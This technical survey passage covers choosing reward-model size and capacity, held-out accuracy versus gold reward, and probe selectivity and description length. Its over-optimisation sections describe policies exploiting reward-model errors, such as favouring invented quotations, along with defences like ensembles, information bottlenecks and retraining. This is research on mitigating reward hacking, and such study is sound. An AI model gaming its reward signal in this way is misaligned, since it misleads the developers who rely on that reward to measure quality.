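Sampling is a further difficulty for language models, since a sampler has to explore a space with millions or billions of dimensions. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe the usual approach, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It takes small training steps on batches of data and adds random noise to each one. Starting from trained parameters $w^*$, the developer estimates a local learning coefficient:

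$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w^\beta[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The sampler stays near $w^*$, so the estimate describes only the region around one trained model. The free energy depends on the smallest coefficient among all the best settings, and that coefficient may occur outside this region. A reward model trained for one pass also hasn't reached a minimum of its training loss, so the sampler may find settings with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues add that the method is not guaranteed to converge and that its step size and other settings take a lot of work to tune when the right answer is unknown.

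Their own algorithm computes the coefficient exactly for models with two parameters whose extra loss behaves like a polynomial. Its results are useful for checking a sampler on small problems, and they show that adding layers to a network with repeated weights can lower the coefficient. The algorithm doesn't extend to adapters with thousands of parameters.

In *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025) try to save computation by estimating WAIC from the samples already drawn for WBIC. Their bound on the error in the total loss grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$, while the difference in penalty between two models that both contain the truth stays constant. The estimate could therefore be too imprecise for choosing between nested reward models.

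Approximating the trace in Takeuchi's criterion (TIC) to save computation can make it count redundant parameters again. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark of quantities meant to predict how well models generalise, includes the penalties from AIC, WAIC and TIC. It computes TIC's trace from diagonal entries alone, because the full matrices are too large to invert. In the two-factor example with a nonzero true weight, each parameter has the same diagonal entry in both matrices, so the approximation counts two parameters when only one matters.

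### Choosing a rank without these criteria

A limited search found no study that uses WAIC, WBIC or sBIC to choose the size of a reward model or the rank of an adapter. Researchers have developed other statistical methods for choosing adapter rank and tested them on general language tasks.

Gao and Tan treat a rank-$r$ update as a sum of $r$ rank-1 components, $b_ja_j^\top$, and measure the size of each by $\lVert b_j\rVert^2\lVert a_j\rVert^2$. For each component, they test the hypothesis that its size in the limit of training is at least some threshold, using how much the size fluctuates during training to estimate the uncertainty. They then remove the components with the strongest evidence against the hypothesis until the total rank meets a fixed budget. On three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, the method performed as well as or better than existing ways to allocate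 rank.

The developer, rather than the test, sets the total capacity. The test also measures a component's size rather than its benefit on new data, so a component that consistently fits noise in the sample can grow large over repeated passes through the same comparisons and survive. The theory behind the p-values assumes that training converges to a stable point, and Gao and Tan's condition for stability includes a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Without weight decay, an adapter doesn't satisfy this, because scaling $b_j$ up and $a_j$ down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Weight decay can remove this freedom.

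*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) starts with rank 16 and uses a Bayesian method called automatic relevance determination, which gives each component its own prior scale and prunes those whose scales shrink towards zero. Rank alone doesn't determine the capacity of a Bayesian adapter. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, show that if every number in $B$ and $A$ has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then every entry of $BA$ has variance $rs^4$. For small updates, the prior means and covariances of the predictions depend on rank only through this variance. A rank-4 adapter with $s = 0.1$ and a rank-16 adapter with $s = 0.071$ therefore have nearly the same spread of predictions, although the second has four times as many parameters.

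Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate this variance before training, from how the pretrained model's errors correlate across examples. On four text-classification tasks, the resulting prior gave a lower test loss than one chosen using an approximation to the evidence in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Choosing the prior by validation loss reduced the test loss by a further 0.03 to 0.09 per example. The developer still has to choose the rank.

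### Independence

Like AIC and BIC, the criteria for singular models assume independent examples from one population. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending Watanabe's theory beyond this case as an open problem. WAIC has the same weakness as AIC when every comparison appears twice. Its fit term doubles but its penalty stays the same, because the narrower posterior halves each variance in the penalty while the number of variances doubles.

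For WAIC, a developer can fix this by treating each group as one example and using the joint probability of all its labels. With two copies, the log-probability of the pair has four times the variance of a single copy's. The narrower posterior has already halved that variance, so the penalty doubles along with the fit. With real data, a group could be all the labels from one prompt or one annotator, and WAIC would then estimate the loss on new prompts or new annotators. *Bayesian Model Selection with an Application to Cosmology* (2025) instead transforms correlated measurements into uncorrelated ones before computing WAIC. This kind of transformation doesn't apply to preferences because they are yes-or-no labels.

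Regrouping doesn't stop redundant comparisons from exaggerating how strongly the data favour one model over another under WBIC or sBIC. Both criteria approximate the evidence, which multiplies the probabilities of labels within a group as though they were independent.

The estimator from Kuśmierczyk and colleagues is vulnerable for a different reason. It assumes that labels are independent given the true update, so it attributes all correlation between errors to that update. For each pair of examples, it multiplies the two errors by the similarity of the two examples' gradients. An annotator's repeated errors on similar prompts would make these products larger, much as they increase the design effect. The estimated variance would then be too high, and the prior would allow the adapter more capacity than the preferences justify.

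## Choosing the size of a reward model by held-out accuracy and by gold reward

Developers can't work out how large a reward model should be from parameter counts, so they usually train several sizes and compare their accuracy on held-out preferences. Larger models usually score higher, but the gain depends on the test, and sometimes there is none. Held-out accuracy is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, which is a language model that gives better answers after training against the reward model.

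### Size and held-out scores

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes counted as preferred. After a single pass through the data, the effect of size depended on what the test measured:

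- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that has a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or fluent text that is off topic. The loss fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes.
- Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. More data didn't help the 1.5-billion model on any of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved across the board.
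- Subjective tests use the preferences of people or of GPT-4. The loss soon stopped falling at every size, and sometimes rose. The smallest model was clearly different from the other two, but the 72-billion model was no better than the 7-billion one.

The smallest model's failure on the objective tests looks like under-fitting. A larger backbone can express more functions, but it also has more knowledge from pretraining, and a reward model that can't do the mathematics can't learn to prefer the correct proof. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages of size.

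Wang and colleagues suspect that the loss rises on the subjective tests because Stack Exchange voters and the tests' judges reward different things, rather than because of over-fitting. They measured the length of answers and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, then refitted the predictions on each test with these style features included, so that a preference for long answers could no longer decide the comparison. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on preferences from people, though still slightly worse on those from GPT-4. More training data still brought no improvement, so style can't fully explain the rising loss.

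The models first learned to favour longer answers. Early in training, they were right 82 per cent of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 per cent when voters had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised accuracy when the shorter answer was preferred and left it about the same when the longer one was. Larger models also relied less on length, which puts them at a disadvantage on a test whose judges like long answers.

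Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on three smaller preference datasets, keeping the version with the lowest validation loss. The models in the table did not train on Stack Exchange first, and the scores are accuracies in per cent, corrected for style:

| Training comparisons | Chatbot users' preferences, 7B / 72B | Correct exam answers, 7B / 72B | Harmlessness, 7B / 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
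| 7,000 | 63.3 / 64.8 | 63.6 / 70.2 | 72.7 / 69.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.2 / 65.1 | 65.6 / 72.4 | 69.7 / 69.6 |
| 800,000 | 66.2 / 68.1 | 68.0 / 79.0 | 62.9 / 60.5 |

The larger model had about 10 million parameters for each of the 7,000 comparisons, and it still did better on two of the three tests. It did slightly worse on harmlessness, where the choice of dataset mattered much more than model size.

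Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, found a clearer benefit from size. They trained reward models on Chinese preference data and tested them on comparisons labelled by people. Accuracy rose as the backbone grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and as the amount of data increased. The source of the labels also mattered. A 72-billion-parameter model reached 85.2 per cent on prompts from public datasets when trained on about 38,000 human-labelled comparisons, and 77.8 per cent when trained on about 332,000 labelled by GPT-4o. The test favours the human labels somewhat, because people labelled it under the same procedure.

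Larger reward models don't always score higher. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point to two families in which the smaller model has the higher average over three benchmarks. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model averages 73.9 and its 20-billion model 73.6, while Skywork's 8-billion model averages 77.5 and its 27-billion model 73.8. The Skywork models have different backbones, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

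In both families, the larger model scores higher on RewardBench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, but has a lower average because it scores much lower on another, RMB. On the Chinese benchmark of Wen and colleagues, a later version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model is about 3 points more accurate than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. A developer choosing between the two sizes could therefore pick either, depending on the benchmark.

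Chen, Li and colleagues trained reward models that write out their reasoning before naming the better answer, whereas all of the models above output a score directly. They found that larger models were consistently better, with averages of 73.9 at 7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion.

### Accuracy and the trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model that a developer trains against the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, so accuracy alone may not be enough to choose a reward model.

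The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to give long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers. All the reward models had the same architecture, but they differed in accuracy because the researchers stopped training at different points. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance, 64 to 77 for factuality and 44 to 70 for completeness. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy.

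This is weak evidence for preferring a less accurate reward model. Other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracies (69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 per cent) were hardly higher than those of the best models being tested. The researchers also picked the best policy from many combinations of reward model and training time, and their settings list only one random seed. Since most of the reward models were only moderately accurate, the run that scored highest by chance was likely to use one of them. The experiment also varied training time rather than size.

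Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to over-fitting. But the most accurate reward model was the one that ranked held-out answers best, so its rankings had not over-fitted. It may have become overconfident, which accuracy doesn't measure.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better-supported explanation of how an accurate reward model can train a policy badly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough among the answers the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1. Even if the order is perfect, training will barely change the policy.

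They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

In the main experiment, the researchers used a large reward model called ArmoRM in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale so that differences in variance don't come from the choice of units.

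| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial reward model with compressed scores.

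The finding is mainly about how fast training raises the true reward. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could even fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance, and training with it raised its own score the most but did not produce the highest true reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

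Reward variance doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Over-optimisation and over-fitting

Over-optimisation, in which training pushes the reward model's score so far that true quality falls, can happen even when held-out accuracy is good. Suppose a reward model's scores for ordinary answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their true quality, which gives an accuracy of about 75 per cent. One answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, which makes it 3 standard deviations worse than average, but the reward model always scores it highest. Only about 0.2 per cent of held-out pairs include such an answer, so it hardly affects accuracy. Best-of-N sampling finds it much more often:

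| Answers to choose from | Chance that one has an invented quotation | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | -1.1 |

Like the earlier bonus for "Certainly", this mistake is over-fitting only if other annotators don't share the preference behind it. If invented quotations fool annotators in general, the reward model predicts their preferences correctly, and collecting more of the same labels will reinforce the mistake. In both cases, ordinary held-out pairs provide little information about the answers that a strongly optimised policy will give.

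### Gold-reward experiments

Researchers can't ask people to judge every answer at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is the gold reward. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against these smaller models, whose score is the proxy reward. They could then measure the gold reward of any answer without asking people to judge it.

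They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is to give the answer than the starting policy was. For best-of-N sampling, the conventional value is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

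$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ how quickly it fades, and each method has its own values. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

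The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones led to higher gold rewards. Each doubling in parameter count changed the coefficients by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, and the benefit of a larger proxy came mostly from a smaller $\beta$. Larger policies started with higher gold rewards and gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold rewards peaked at about the same divergence.

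More data also helped, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, so increasing their size had almost no benefit.

This design leaves out one source of over-optimisation, the mistakes that human annotators share. The proxy is trained on the gold model's own labels, so any fall in gold reward must come from what the proxy failed to learn. A reward model trained on human labels can also learn the annotators' shared mistakes, so it may fail sooner.

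### How the best gold reward grows with data

Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) looked for the missing pattern in the amount of data. Their theory treats optimisation as choosing from a pool of answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ answers is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. This bound grows very slowly with $m$ because extreme values are rare.

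A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and a policy has no information about the rest. If only a fraction $p$ of answers suit a given prompt, about $2pM$ known ones remain to choose from. The KL divergence imposes a second limit. If it is at most $K$, then for every $t > 0$ the average gain in gold reward is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The lowest value of this bound, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, the two limits give

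$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair once and choose the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. For large datasets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound, because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough answers.

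The divergence worth allowing therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that number raises the divergence by only about 0.7, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 6.2.

In this theory, the gold reward levels off but does not fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Whatever the policy then chooses, its gold reward equals its proxy reward on average, so optimising the proxy further can't reduce the expected gold reward. Over-optimisation requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the evidence supports. If an answer appeared in only one comparison, maximum likelihood could push its score to infinity, as in the three-answer example of Zhu and colleagues, whereas the proxy in the proof would keep its score close to the average.

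The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained each proxy for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 from each prompt. They then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward its choices reached for any number of answers.

For the 0.6-billion proxy with noiseless labels, this peak was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit). A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, while lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fit much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. Returns therefore diminish strongly as $M$ grows, but for this proxy the data don't favor $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$.

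When label noise changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the 0.6-billion proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ (0.954 against 0.951). With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin.

The two formulas are nearly indistinguishable at these dataset sizes. Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add about 9 per cent of the improvement seen over the whole range according to $\sqrt{\log M}$, and about 11 per cent according to $\log M$. Even a thousandfold increase would add 85 per cent with the first formula and 111 per cent with the second.

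Aouad and colleagues checked their results with exponential tilting, which weights each answer in the pool in proportion to $e^{\beta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation. The fits were about the same. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies. Their theory also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, whereas the gold rewards for all four prompts they examined had a longer tail towards low values than high ones.

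The experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts or more updates. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons and every update used 600, so the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000 and the number of updates from 1 to 500, both in proportion to $M$. A trend that is linear in $\log M$ is therefore also linear in the logarithm of either number. With only 600 comparisons, the proxy may have done badly because a single update left it barely trained, rather than because the comparisons contained too little information.

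A developer could separate these effects by fixing the total at 30,000 comparisons and taking them from either 100 or 1,000 prompts. If comparisons from the same prompt are correlated, the effective sample size would be much larger with 1,000 prompts. Both proxies would have the same number of comparisons and updates, so any difference in peak gold reward would come from the prompts.

These fits don't rank the three sizes either, because $R^2$ only measures how well a formula describes each proxy's improvement with data. A developer choosing a size by gold reward would compare each size's peak. A real product has no gold model, so people would have to judge answers at several levels of optimisation for each size.

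### Restricting a reward model without making it smaller

A developer can also keep a large backbone and limit what the reward model does with it. Yuchun Miao and colleagues introduced one such method, InfoRM, in 2024. It compresses each answer into a short random vector $s$ before scoring it, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p(s \mid x, y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

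Here $p(s \mid x,y)$ is the distribution of the vector for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution. If the vector had this same distribution for every answer, it would contain no information about the answers and the penalty would be zero. The model therefore keeps a feature only if the feature reduces the preference loss by more than it increases the penalty. This method is called an information bottleneck.

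Miao and colleagues tested reward models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In their gold-reward experiments, gold reward eventually fell for policies trained against ordinary reward models, and InfoRM largely prevented this decline. Over-optimised answers also tended to produce outlying vectors, which a developer could use as a warning during training.

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Jiwoo Hong and colleagues proposed a simpler restriction, a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero. They trace over-optimisation to the activation vectors that the backbone passes to the head. The lengths of these vectors become too spread out during training, which leads to extreme scores. Reward models with 8 billion parameters trained with the penalty beat the best existing ones of that size by more than 5 per cent on difficult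 preference tests. When the researchers trained a policy with one of these models, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots, rose by 7 per cent and its answers became 40 per cent shorter.

Wen and colleagues penalise the average squared score instead, to stabilise training. Their formula as written gives the penalty full weight, which severely limits the model's confidence. If people always preferred one of two answers, scores of about 0.34 and -0.34 would minimise the total loss, giving the preferred answer a probability of only 66 per cent. Accuracy wouldn't reveal this limit, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Their published comparisons vary the training data rather than the penalty, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

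An ensemble combines several reward models that differ in their random starting values or the order of their data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested two cautious ways of combining the models' scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance between models. Suppose five reward models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer scores of 5, 4, 3, 1 and -1. The second answer has the higher average, at 2.4, but the first ranks higher under the lowest-score rule, by 2 to -1.

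Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues, with and without wrong labels for a quarter of the comparisons. For best-of-N sampling, the cautious ensembles almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. For reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

An ensemble can't correct mistakes that all its members make. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of members, just as they reduce the effective sample size. Five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

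Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found this limit in practice in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models with similar held-out accuracy gave very different scores to the answers of optimised policies, so combining them into an ensemble helped. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some policies still exploited errors that every member shared.

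### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Instead of restricting the reward model, a developer can collect new comparisons of the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimise again. In the earlier example, invented quotations appear in one answer in 1,000 before optimisation, but in 63 per cent of the answers the reward model picks as the best of 1,000. Annotators who check quotations would then correct the reward model's mistake within a few dozen comparisons, but annotators who don't check them would reinforce it.

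Razin and colleagues' results also support using the policy's own answers. The reward model trained only on them was the most accurate on such answers and the least accurate on the existing dataset. A developer who always tests on the original held-out data could therefore reject the reward model that best suits the current policy.

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi used a gold-reward design to study repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold preferences, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the last. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Runs that started elsewhere, such as from the previous round's policy, often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

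## Control tasks and description length for linguistic probes

Held-out accuracy can also mislead researchers who use probes to find out what a language model represents. ELMo, a language model from 2018, gives each word a fixed vector in its embedding layer (layer 0), and two further layers adjust that vector to fit the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from these layers. A probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.0 per cent of words correctly from ELMo's second layer. The same kind of probe reached 97.1 per cent when they replaced both upper layers with a network of random weights, so by accuracy alone, training those layers seems to have added nothing.

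Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because both probes predict well on new sentences. The researcher needs to know how much of that success comes from the probe memorising words.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's answer is to give the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. For each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, they draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in real text. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag. If "cat" happens to draw "preposition", it is a preposition in every sentence. They call this a control task, and define

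$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Since words recur, a probe that memorises the random tags also scores well on new sentences. The best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

The experiments used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English with annotated grammar, and ELMo's first layer. The scores are percentages:

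| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Even the linear probe can memorise a great deal. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises its parameter count from about 46,000 to about 1.07 million, and improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Nearly all the extra capacity therefore goes unused on the real task, where cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy.

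Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of restricting capacity, with mixed results:

- Reducing the number of hidden units, or the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, raised selectivity at little cost in accuracy. The best widths were about 10 units for parts of speech and 50 for a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically.
- Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech, since the probe learned the real tags from fewer examples than the random ones. On the dependency task it sharply reduced real accuracy.
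- Weight decay worked at the right strength, especially on the dependency task, but finding that strength took a search.
- Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help probes with hidden layers. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the two-layer part-of-speech probe from 4.2 to 3.4.
- Early stopping had little effect on parts of speech, though it helped the multilayer probes on the dependency task.

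Methods that aim to close the gap between training and test accuracy can easily fail here, because memorising words that recur creates no gap.

Measuring selectivity doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for more of it. On the dependency task, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) reached 89.0 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent with a selectivity of -0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that the hidden-layer probe may be the better choice if ELMo stores some of its grammar non-linearly. They picked their recommended settings by hand, and for the bilinear probe they chose one with 91.0 per cent accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9, although dropout gave 90.4 per cent accuracy and a selectivity of 16.7.

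Selectivity is also hard to interpret when comparing layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. This is plausible, and it means that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A layer could become more selective by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better.

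### The cost of sending the labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, a label that the probe gave probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that. The description length is the total number of bits.

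One way to count the cost of the probe is the variational code. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$ over the weights. Training produces a distribution $\beta$ over weights instead of a single setting, and the length is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[B(\theta)\big]$$

where $B(\theta)$ is the number of bits it takes to send all the labels using a probe with weights $\theta$. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second the average cost of the labels. A weight is cheap if its exact value doesn't matter. Suppose the prior for one weight is a standard normal distribution. If the weight has a mean of 1, specifying it to a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits, and to 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. If $\beta$ leaves the weight at its prior, it costs nothing. Voita and Titov use a prior that encourages the probe to drop whole units,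 so training also selects the probe's size.

The online code avoids describing the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random starting values and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels at full price. Both then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the result to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks before the third, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the length is

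$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose 400 words, each with one of four possible tags, are split into blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block takes 2 bits per word to encode on any task. Suppose the probe then gives the correct tag on the real task a typical probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.8 in the third, but only 0.3 and 0.5 on the control task, which it learns more slowly.

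| Block | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Words 101–200 | 100 bits | 174 bits |
| Words 201–400 | 64 bits | 200 bits |
| Total | 364 bits | 574 bits |

After training on all 400 words, the two probes might be equally accurate. The control code is still longer because the control probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

### Where accuracy and description length disagree

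Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with the part-of-speech data from Hewitt and Liang's experiments. They used eleven blocks, the first with 0.1 per cent of the words and the last with half of them. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with lengths in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
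|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This layer doesn't encode context, so the probe can't distinguish "love" the noun from "love" the verb, whereas the random tag of "love" is the same in every sentence. Under both codes, the description length is still 1.6 or 1.7 times as long for the random tags as for the real ones.

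The variational code also produced probes of very different sizes for the two tasks. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, about 40,000 of its 2.07 million weights. The probe for random tags kept about 307,000 weights.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of them had higher accuracy on the random tags than on the real ones, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length. However, code length and selectivity rank these two layers differently. Layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags, while layer 2 has the larger gap between real and control accuracy.

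The codes can also separate trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does, which was the problem that prompted this work. Randomising the upper layers of ELMo lowered part-of-speech accuracy on a second dataset only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but lengthened the online code from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The two codes didn't always rank the layers the same way. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one, at 54,300 bits against 56,800, while the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

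The online code is less decisive for choosing capacity. On real tags at layer 1, its length ranged only from 87,000 to 96,000 bits over the ten designs. The shortest codes came from a single hidden layer of 100 or 250 units, but the code for 1,000 units was only 1,000 bits longer. Voita and Titov tested neither a linear probe nor one with 10 units, so we can't tell from their results whether the small probes that Hewitt and Liang recommend would have given the shortest code.

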